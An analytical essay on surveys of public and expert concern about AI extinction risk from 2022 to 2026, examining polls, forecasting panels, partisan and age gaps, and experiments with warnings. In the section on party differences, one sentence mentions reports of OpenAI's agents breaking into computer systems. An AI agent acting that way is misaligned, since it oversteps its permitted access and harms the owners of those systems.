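Extinction from a failure to control AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, which includes it. Different researchers answered each question, but the gap between their answers suggests that experts, like the people in YouGov's polls, find a danger more likely when the question describes it in more detail.

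Only 149 researchers answered the general question about extinction in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023. With standard deviations of 22.1 and 23 points, the margin of error for the change in the mean is

1.96 × √(22.1²/149 + 23²/1,321) ≈ 3.8 points

The mean rose by half a point, but the true change could be between a fall of about three points and a rise of about four. A large increase in perceived risk is very unlikely, but a small one is possible.

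The fall from 14% to 9% is too large to be due to chance, because many more people answered that question. Researchers also gave less probability to extremely good outcomes, so the fall doesn't mean they had become optimists.

Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points. The researchers knew far more about the new models and had changed their forecasts in response, but did not see extinction as more likely. This is good evidence that, at least among researchers, concern does not simply rise with perceived progress.

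Someone who gives the same 5% probability as before may still worry more if the danger now seems 13 years closer, but there is little sign of this in the researchers' other answers. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, only slightly more than in 2022. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one.

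Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, which could bias the estimates of risk but matters less for the change between the surveys.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, ran another in 2024. In July 2025 its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote that the results "should be out soon" in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). That October the group published an explanation of its methods on its blog, but no results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relied on the 2023 survey.

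The 2023 answers are now a poor guide to what researchers think about AI's progress. Researchers then gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Three years later, AI had settled several famous open problems in mathematics and computer science.

### Why a sooner date need not mean a higher risk

The questions in the table had no deadline. If any catastrophe would follow soon after human-level AI arrives, then

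risk by a given year = chance that AI arrives by then × chance that it causes extinction

Take a researcher who is sure that human-level AI will arrive eventually, thinks it has a 10% chance of causing extinction when it does, and shares the survey's forecasts of when that will be:

In 2022, risk by 2060: 50% × 10% = 5%

In 2023, risk by 2047: 50% × 10% = 5%

In both years, risk with no deadline: 100% × 10% = 10%

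In 2023, this researcher expects the danger much sooner but would still give the same answer to a question without a deadline. Grace and colleagues added a version that asked about the next 100 years, but only in 2023, when the median answer was 5%. A century is also so long that moving the expected date from 2060 to 2047 would barely affect the answer. A question about the next 10 or 15 years would be much more sensitive to that change.

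The calculation assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, but many forecasters disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked forecasters for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave one answer for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

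| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid AI progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would happen, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. With rapid progress, the forecast risk is about 12 times higher for the nearest date and five times higher for the later dates.

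So these experts do think faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. But a year of impressive releases might still change their overall estimates very little. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities and p were the chance of rapid progress, the risk by 2100 would be

2% × (1 − p) + 10% × p

If the releases raised p from 20% to 40%, the risk would rise from 3.6% to 5.2%. Someone who answers surveys in round numbers might say 5% both times.

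A new system can also make advanced AI seem both closer and safer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a Harvard event in March 2026 at which Greg Kestin asked whether chatbots might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. A researcher persuaded of this in 2023 could have brought forward their forecast for advanced AI and still lowered their estimate of the risk.

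### Repeated panels of forecasters

The survey of slow and rapid progress was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025. The panel will run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. It includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of forecasting geopolitical events. Panelists take more care than most poll respondents. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

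In April and May 2026 the panel again answered a question from its first survey about how large AI's impact will be by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

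Those nine months included both the lull after GPT-5 and the alarm of February 2026. By the end, the specialists were more impressed with AI's prospects, while the public's views had hardly changed. Public opinion also changed little in polls from early 2026, even as AI advanced quickly.

However, the groups that expected AI to have the biggest impact were also the most optimistic about it. In the same survey, 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

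If AGI arrives this century, the panel's median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The question defined AGI as AI that beats all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Despite the title, the Forecasting Research Institute gives no earlier AGI dates from the panel, so these forecasts don't show that its timelines became shorter. The question asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from asking when it will exist. The institute had already revised its first report after critics pointed out a similar problem with another question.

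The panel also cannot show whether estimates of risk moved with timelines. The closest earlier figures come from a tournament that the institute held in 2022, before ChatGPT. Longterm Wiki reports that the tournament's experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, compared with 9% for superforecasters. In 2026 the panel's median expert said 15%, even assuming rapid AI progress. Experts may have become less worried, or the institute may have recruited less worried experts.

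Even attentive forecasters can underestimate how fast AI is improving. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to handle 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

### Changes of mind that an average can hide

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the institute's impact question twice, about 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one level. Roughly a quarter therefore changed their answers substantially, but the increases and decreases mostly cancelled out. The surveys by Grace and colleagues don't match people's answers from one survey to the next, so just as many people could have changed their answers while the median stayed at 5%.

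A different mix of respondents can also create a trend when nobody has changed their mind. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If 20% of a survey's respondents came from the concerned camp one year and 30% the next, the average would rise by half:

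First year: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.12 ≈ 4.1%

Second year: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0.12 ≈ 6.1%

Groups surveyed about AI can differ widely in how worried they are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of its forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the 2023 survey of researchers, only 38% put the chance at 10% or higher. Many of Epoch AI's forecasters seem to have been close to the AI safety community, where people who expect human-level AI soon often also give high estimates of risk. That doesn't show that expecting it sooner makes someone more worried, since people who already fear AI may be more likely to join that community.

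Following individuals avoids this problem, though only a few publish their forecasts regularly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks forecasters whom its author considers to have good records. They include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario about very rapid AI progress. The forecasters' dates for AGI tended to move earlier in 2023 and 2024, then later in 2025. Everyone in the chart who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group then moved its dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

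These are a few forecasters, and their predicted dates for AGI don't measure how worried they were. But in 2025 they were concluding that AGI was further away than they had thought, while YouGov found more Americans concerned about AI causing human extinction. Americans that year can't have been reacting to a belief among these forecasters that progress was speeding up.

Kestin and Soares also questioned the same 89 people before and after the Harvard event, which was about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Afterward, 29 raised their estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

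Experts may therefore be hard to persuade because they have already heard the arguments. Ten people are too few to establish that, and Soares co-wrote both the study and the book and gave the talk. But if it is true, the researchers' steady estimates don't show that the public would react to a new model in the same way.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed greatly about what it would do by 2030.

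| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

People can therefore agree about what AI can do now and still disagree about how fast it is improving. Questions like Gallup's, about whether AI does a task better than people, leave out much of perceived progress.

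Daily experience with AI probably explains part of the gap. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents working interactively with the company's staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff may also know about unreleased models. But people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and employees have reasons to believe in the company's products.

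*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that employed Americans thought AI could cover 28% of their own working hours by 2030, on average, while Anthropic's staff thought it could cover 75%. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was almost equally strong in both groups. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the public and the staff disagree much more about how capable AI will become than about how a given level of capability would affect jobs.

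People who expect faster AI progress, then, also tend to expect more unemployment. Someone who came to share the staff's forecasts might well share their expectations about jobs too. Fear of extinction may work differently, because it also depends on whether people think anyone can control advanced AI. Several Anthropic employees publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction that September, and their chief executive was among the leaders calling for slower development, but their statements don't show how worried the rest of the staff were.

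## Is perceived progress the cause, or do warnings, incidents and party loyalty explain the changes?

Perceived progress could explain why concern about AI rose among Americans of all ages and both parties in 2023. Since then, concern has grown among liberals and young adults but not among conservatives or people over 50. Perceived progress can't by itself explain that difference, because all these groups lived through the same AI releases.

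National averages can't show which explanation is right, because releases, warnings and incidents often came within weeks of each other and a single trend line fits several explanations equally well. Comparing groups helps because each explanation implies a different pattern by party, age, country and use of AI. Experiments also help because researchers can show people a warning without releasing a new model.

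### Liberals and conservatives moved apart

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, YouGov found that the figures were 61% and 44%. The change among liberals minus the change among conservatives is

(61 − 42) − (44 − 45) = 19 − (−1) = 20 points

Economists call this a difference in differences. Anything that raised worry by the same amount in both groups cancels out, including a famous release that everyone noticed. The remaining 20 points must come from something that affected the groups differently. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the margin of error would be about 14 points even if each poll had only about 330 people in each group, with the usual weighting.

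The same objection applies to incidents and warnings, since conservatives could also read about OpenAI's agents breaking into computer systems. But the calculation doesn't rule out an effect from progress, incidents or warnings. Progress could have raised worry among both liberals and conservatives while something else lowered it among conservatives. Some people may also have started or stopped calling themselves liberal, which would change who is in each group.

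Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by about 15 points in both parties, as we would expect if both were reacting to the same thing. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% to 46%. The share of Republicans reached 59%, and the national total for 2021 implies it started in the low or mid-40s. By June 2025, the share had risen again to 51% among Democrats but fallen to 50% among Republicans.

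Trust in the government changed even more. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults with answers from 2024.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

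The national figure for distrust of companies was 59% in both years, which hides the fact that the parties moved in opposite directions.

The change of president is the obvious explanation for the first row. The reversal was already visible in March 2025, about two months after Trump returned to office, and AI had not changed enough in that time to cause it. Using a differently worded question, Pew Research Center found that 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans distrusted the United States to regulate AI. More Democrats trusted the European Union to do it (54%) than trusted the United States (36%).

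### Could both parties be reacting to the same progress?

People may draw different conclusions from the same advance, depending on whether they trust whoever is in charge. A more powerful AI system could alarm a Democrat who thinks the government won't control it and reassure a Republican who thinks it will help the country compete with China. In that case, perceived progress would still cause worry, but whether a person became worried would depend on their party.

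An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that people worry about catastrophe only if they think AI is becoming very powerful and also lack confidence in the government to regulate it. Suppose too that the share who think AI is becoming very powerful rises from 60% to 80% in both parties. If the two beliefs are independent, Pew's figures for confidence in the government give

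Democrats: 60% × 54% ≈ 32%, rising to 80% × 74% ≈ 59%

Republicans: 60% × 70% = 42%, rising to 80% × 61% ≈ 49%

Worry rose by 27 points among Democrats and seven among Republicans, though both saw the same progress. Without any progress, worry would have risen by 12 points among Democrats and fallen by about five among Republicans.

In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, Democrats were only seven percentage points more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing faster than they had expected. This supports the assumption that the parties see progress similarly. The gap is too small to explain much of the difference in how worried they are.

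The timing also gives this account some support, because the parties' levels of trust had reversed well before Democrats became clearly more worried than Republicans. In October 2025, political views did not predict concern in *Study Report*, a study of 403 Americans by Travis M. on the website Clearer Thinking. Of the 16 possible problems participants rated, from deepfakes to superintelligence, conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, but ideology had no clear link with concern about the other 14. A divide as wide as the one YouGov found in September 2026 would appear as a correlation of about 0.13. With 403 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.10, so the study could have missed a somewhat smaller divide.

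Democrats were more worried than Republicans by early 2026, when YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. That September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious. So the gap between the parties opened, or at least widened, during a year of fast progress.

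But party leaders took clearer sides that year. Trump dismissed fears about human survival, and most of the members of Congress who demanded action in September were Democrats. Each party's supporters may have followed their leaders without thinking much about AI's abilities, though that can't explain why YouGov found worry rising in Britain too. Pollsters could help separate these explanations by asking the same people how fast they think AI is advancing, whether they trust the government and how worried they are, especially if they asked again after a new AI model is released.

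### Why did young adults become more concerned?

Pew Research Center reports the share of each age group that is more concerned than excited about AI. The last column shows the share that expects AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

| Age | December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 55% | 61% to 73% |
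| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 66% to 74% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 47% | 69% to 72% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 59% | 58% to 63% |

Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. This even rise suggests a common cause, which could have been chatbots, the warnings about them or both. After 2024, the changes differed by age. Concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and by four among those aged 30 to 49, but it was unchanged in the oldest group and fell by nine points among people aged 50 to 64.

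Job fears fit this later pattern well. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, followed by those aged 30 to 49, 65 and over, and 50 to 64. The changes in concern follow the same order, which would happen one time in 24 if the two were unrelated. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, and a general dislike of AI could have made young people gloomier on both questions.

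Perceived pace is a weaker explanation, because young and middle-aged adults gave Quinnipiac similar answers about how fast AI was developing. Young people could still have reacted more strongly to the same pace, since they have more of their working lives ahead.

Age and party overlap, so each may explain part of the other's apparent effect on concern. The Washington Times (2026) notes that Democrats have a substantial edge among younger registered voters, and reports an Axios-Harris poll in which 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. But age probably explains little of the 20-point divide between liberals and conservatives. If adults under 30 made up 30% of liberals and 15% of conservatives, and their fear of extinction had risen by 13 points after 2023, as their general concern did, age would account for only about two points of the divide.

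Pew's question doesn't mention extinction, so the later rise in young adults' general concern can't show whether they also became more afraid of an AI catastrophe. Young adults were already the most worried about extinction in 2023, but some of that fear had little to do with AI. YouGov found about equally large age gaps on asteroid impacts and alien invasions, though none on nuclear weapons or world war.

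### The same chatbots, different countries

People in most countries can use much the same AI systems, but their feelings about AI vary widely by country. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Pew also found that about half were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) gives the lowest shares of people more concerned than excited as 16% in South Korea and 19% in India.

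AI's abilities can't explain why the American figure is about three times South Korea's. News coverage, national politics, job markets and attitudes to technology might. However, the claim about perceived progress concerns how worry changes, not how high it is. South Koreans could start from a low level of worry and still become more worried after each jump in perceived progress, but one survey can't show whether they do.

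The polling firm Ipsos has asked about AI every year since 2022. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, describes a sudden shift in attitudes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change since. The shift is consistent with ChatGPT affecting many countries at once. But attitudes stayed about the same between 2023 and 2026 while AI's abilities grew greatly, which is evidence against the idea that worry keeps rising with those abilities.

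Ipsos asks whether products and services that use AI make people nervous, which is a very different question from whether they worry about extinction. Yearly surveys can also miss a rise or fall that lasts only a few months, and Stanford HAI notes that the participating countries have changed over time. An average across countries could also hide opposite changes in different countries.

The differences between countries seem to persist. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons said AI products made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries, and only 29% were excited. Canadians, Australians and Americans are also more nervous and less excited than average, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. This may be partly because these countries share a language, and therefore much of their news, entertainment and commentary about AI.

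Trust in government is another possible reason. Stanford HAI reports that, on average, 54% of people trust their own government to regulate AI, with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to do so. The questions may differ too much for an exact comparison, but trust also differs between American Democrats and Republicans, so this explanation is worth testing properly across countries.

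### Does using AI make people more afraid of it?

Frequent AI users have the best view of its progress, so if perceived progress drives worry about catastrophe, they should worry more than other people. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of frequent users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. Frequent users weren't simply more anxious about everything, since 70% of them worried about nuclear weapons ending humanity, compared with 69% of people who never used AI.

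If using AI caused that difference, worry should have grown as chatbots spread. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, although the question changed slightly. If all the new users had been people who never used AI, and each became as worried as a frequent user, national concern would have risen by

(44% − 18%) × (63 − 37) ≈ 7 points

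YouGov's national figure was almost the same in the spring of 2026 as in April 2023, though something else might have lowered worry by a similar amount. Using AI may also not make people afraid, and those who found it both impressive and frightening may have been quicker to try it. The seven points are an upper limit because many new users open a chatbot only occasionally, so the figures don't rule out a small effect.

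But weekly AI users in YouGov's March 2025 poll were much less likely than other people to expect AI to harm society. The two findings are compatible, because someone who thinks AI is very capable may expect it to cure diseases and also think it could escape human control, while someone who thinks it is mostly hype may expect only spam and lost jobs. However, the findings are two years apart, and the frequent users of 2023 were early adopters, who may have differed from the weekly users of 2025.

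In the Clearer Thinking study, Travis M. found that people who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less worried on average across the 16 problems. Most of those problems involved present or near-term harms, so averaging could have hidden a link between knowledge and fear of extinction.

Many people seem to worry about AI's effects on society without having had a bad experience with it themselves. In the same study, 43% were more concerned about its effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it, yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and only 16% expected a positive one. Much of the worry about society probably comes from news and other people rather than from people's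 own experience with chatbots.

### Experiments with warnings

The best evidence that warnings cause fear comes from three online experiments in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments ran between February and June 2024 and included 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans and the rest British. Unlike the Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 study, they had a control group.

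Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

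People who read headlines about AI's threats to humanity became more likely to think AI could cause such a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the 0.31-point rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The headlines did not consistently change how worried people were about present harms.

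Even a quarter of a point could matter in a poll. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a rise of 0.28 could increase the share above a cutoff from 50% to about 59%. That increase of about nine percentage points is similar in size to several of the largest changes in national polls since 2022. However, every participant in that group read five alarming headlines and then answered the questions. Outside the experiment, many people miss a warning, and those who see it may forget it in the weeks before they are polled.

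The experiments don't show that warnings matter more than progress. The benefits group read headlines about AI's positive capabilities, so comparing its fear of catastrophe with the control group's would partly test the effect of perceived progress. Hoes and Gilardi don't discuss that comparison, concentrating instead on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. A fuller test would show some people an impressive new system, others a warning from a well-known researcher, others both, and a control group neither. If the impressive system alone raised fear, that would show that perceived progress can raise fear without prominent people interpreting it.

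### The Harvard event

A longer argument in person also changed minds. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why superhuman AI would threaten humanity's survival. Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a discussion with him that lasted about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

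The rise in the median makes the effect look larger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so when the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up, the median rose 20 points, even though 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The mean rose by only six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The average increase was 12 points among people who had heard a little about the subject before, and three among those who had heard a great deal.

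The audience was also unusual. About 180 people chose to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their average estimate before the talk was three times the 16.2% that AI researchers had given in 2023, although the Harvard question asked them to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. People who choose to hear an argument may be more willing to accept it than others.

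Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the results would exaggerate the effect. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have given a higher number because they had just heard an author argue for one. Nobody surveyed them again a month later to see whether the change lasted.

Even so, an argument was enough to raise worry in this audience, without a change in AI's abilities or a new incident during the evening. It may have worked partly by making progress seem faster or more dangerous, but the survey didn't measure that.

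### How researchers separated the causes of worry about climate change

Nobody has yet weighed the main explanations for worry about AI in one statistical study. Worry about climate change offers a comparison. The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, according to *Shifting public opinion on climate change* from The Journalist's Resource. Scientists had not changed their minds, so something other than the evidence must have caused most of the rise and fall.

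*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of concern from 2002 to 2010. It compared this measure with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, elite cues and advocacy campaigns, and also took the economy into account.

The economy and cues from politicians had the largest effects on concern. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress called for action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental measures. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely followed politicians' statements and the economy. Scientific information had very little effect, and extreme weather had none on national opinion.

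*Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) describes one large but brief exception to the weak effect of advocacy. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* raised concern about climate change for about a year after its release in May 2006. Wars and the recession of 2008 lowered concern.

The parallel with AI is a problem for the claim that progress drives worry. A new model is direct evidence that AI is becoming more powerful, much as a heat wave might seem to be direct evidence of a warming climate. If people react to AI as they do to climate change, new models and incidents would not change national opinion much until politicians and other prominent people interpreted them. The reaction to the warnings of September 2026 fits that account.

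But the result may not apply directly to AI. Millions of people use chatbots every day and can see them improve, whereas nobody can directly observe the global climate. American politicians were already divided over climate change by 2002, while both parties' supporters became more concerned about AI in 2023. The study also can't fully rule out that politicians were responding to the public, since a Democrat has more reason to give a speech on climate change when voters already care about it. *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017) later extended the analysis to 2013 and examined how the causes affected one another.

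### What a similar study of AI would need

The climate researchers used a method developed by the political scientist James Stimson to combine different poll questions. It ignores the level of each answer and compares how much each one changes. For example, the ratios of the 2024 figures to the 2023 figures for four questions about AI are

YouGov, extinction: 36 / 46 ≈ 0.78

Gallup, more harm than good: 31 / 40 ≈ 0.78

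Pew, more concerned than excited: 51 / 52 ≈ 0.98

Rethink Priorities, worry in daily life: 40 / 28 ≈ 1.43

The average is 0.99, which suggests that overall concern hardly changed. The full method gives more weight to questions that follow the shared trend. There are only four questions here, and they point in such different directions that it is doubtful they share one.

Travis M. found, however, that individuals who worried more about any one of the 16 problems also tended to worry more about the others, and that a single general factor accounted for about half the variation in answers. So it may make sense to speak of overall concern about AI, if researchers have enough repeated polls to track it.

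Researchers would then need to estimate how concern in each quarter depended on perceived progress, warnings, incidents, job news and statements by each party. Brulle and his colleagues had 36 quarters of data, but only 16 quarters began between ChatGPT's launch and December 2026, and many of those have no poll about extinction.

The clustering of events makes this worse. If releases predict a share R² of the variation in warnings, then the margin of error on the separate effect of warnings grows by a factor of

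√(1 / (1 − R²))

With R² at 0.8, the margin is about 2.2 times as large, and reducing it to its original size would take about five times as much data. Answering the question with quarterly polls would therefore be slow. Surveying the same panel of people every few weeks, with extra rounds in the days after a release, an incident or a warning, could give an answer much sooner.

The table below shows how the evidence so far fits each explanation. "Perceived progress" includes both the speed of improvement and AI's apparent ability, unless the table specifies one of them.

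| Change or difference | Fits well | May have contributed | Fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| General concern rises in every age group and both parties, 2022–23 | Perceived progress and warnings | Job fears, incidents | Party loyalty |
| Extinction concern falls, 2023–24 | Fading novelty | Less attention to the warnings of 2023 | The press reports of a slowdown, which came too late |
| Extinction concern rises, March to June 2025 | Nothing clearly | Party loyalty after the change of president | A famous release |
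| Extinction concern rises among liberals only, 2023–26 | Party loyalty | Progress or warnings that liberals found more alarming | Anything that affected both sides equally |
| General concern rises among adults under 30, 2024–26 | Job fears | Party loyalty | Perceived speed of progress |
| Frequent users are more afraid of extinction, 2023 | AI's apparent ability | Age, and who chose to try AI early | General anxiety |
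| Americans are more concerned than people in most other countries, 2025 | Nothing clearly | Trust in government, news coverage | AI's actual abilities |
| Worry rises in the United States and Britain, September 2026 | Warnings | Incidents, a year of fast progress, American party loyalty | A single new release |

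## What would happen to concern if progress seemed to stall?

If AI progress seemed to stall for a year, fear of extinction would probably fall by a few points, while general concern about AI might hardly change. The record doesn't support a firmer forecast, partly because "stall" can mean at least four different things, and people would not react to them all in the same way.

### Four kinds of stall

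Models could simply stop getting better. Measured ability levelled off in the year after GPT-4, though few people noticed at the time.

Models could also keep improving in ways most people can't see. A company might keep its best system for its own staff, or the gains might come on tasks that take a professional several days, and someone asking a chatbot for a recipe wouldn't notice them. In *Bubble Politics*, an essay written soon after GPT-5's release, Leicht argues that judging AI by its products hides some of the largest risks, such as those from systems that companies use internally.

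If AI kept improving in ways the public could not see, each new version would seem much like the last, just as it would if progress had stopped. Worry could therefore fall just as much even if the danger were still growing.

A third possibility is that investors pull out while research continues. A fourth is that well-known predictions don't come true on time. The scenario *AI 2027* has a year in its title, and Jacob Coxon's warning of September 2026 concerned the end of this decade. Even if AI is far more capable by then, the people who gave those dates could look foolish. GPT-5 caused a similar but milder disappointment, even though it had set a record on METR's measure. According to Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, many people had hoped for a leap like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the new model "seemed to be just fine".

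| Kind of stall | What most people would see | Likely effect on fear of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Models stop improving | New versions that seem much like the old ones | Slow fall |
| Models improve out of sight | The same, until an incident or a leak | Slow fall, then perhaps a sudden rise |
| Investment collapses | Alarming headlines and smaller pensions | Unclear, because economic worries may crowd out others |
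| Predictions fail | Mockery of the people who made them | Small among the public, possibly larger among lawmakers |

The last column is guesswork based on opinion since 2022. The differences between the rows are better established, because investment and technology moved in opposite directions in the autumn of 2026.

On November 5, after midterm voters had backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 share index fell 4.4%, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq index entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. On November 20, the Nasdaq fell another 5.28% and lost all its gains for the year, according to Digital Journal's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis that month, and METR reported the same day that models were still improving rapidly.

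Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, attributes the crash to how companies pay for AI, not to the technology. Interest rates were rising, and most of the largest American cloud companies were borrowing because they spent more on AI than their operations brought in. Investors kept selling even after Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Croucher compares the crash to the end of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt but demand eventually grew enough to use what they had built.

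A long crash could still slow the technology down, since training large models is expensive. Leicht thought in 2025 that investors had already committed most of the funding for the next few years of computing power, so any slowdown would take time to appear.

Public concern can also help cause a stall. Stanciuc links the fall of November 5 to the votes on data centres. Leicht had described how this process could reinforce itself: AI companies need the government's support, which politicians give more readily when the public is enthusiastic, and falling share prices make both politicians and the public less enthusiastic. In a stall of that kind, concern would be high at the start because it was one of the causes. Someone who saw only a graph of concern and progress might conclude that slow progress makes people anxious.

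Many people who see "AI crash" in a headline may assume the technology has failed. There is no YouGov figure for extinction concern from after the November crash, so it isn't yet clear whether they did. Some opponents of AI were not reassured. In the week of the crash, people protested against Anthropic after its shares began trading, and Digital Journal's headline about them began "We don't want to die".

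### A conditional forecast

The simplest way to forecast the effect of a new lull is to assume that opinion will behave as it did before, but the polls show three patterns. Extinction concern in YouGov's polls fell from 46% to 36% in the 20 months after April 2023, or half a point a month. General concern in Pew's polls slipped from 52% to 50% in two years. Extinction concern then rose from 43% to 45% between June 2025 and the spring of 2026, a period that included the whole lull after GPT-5.

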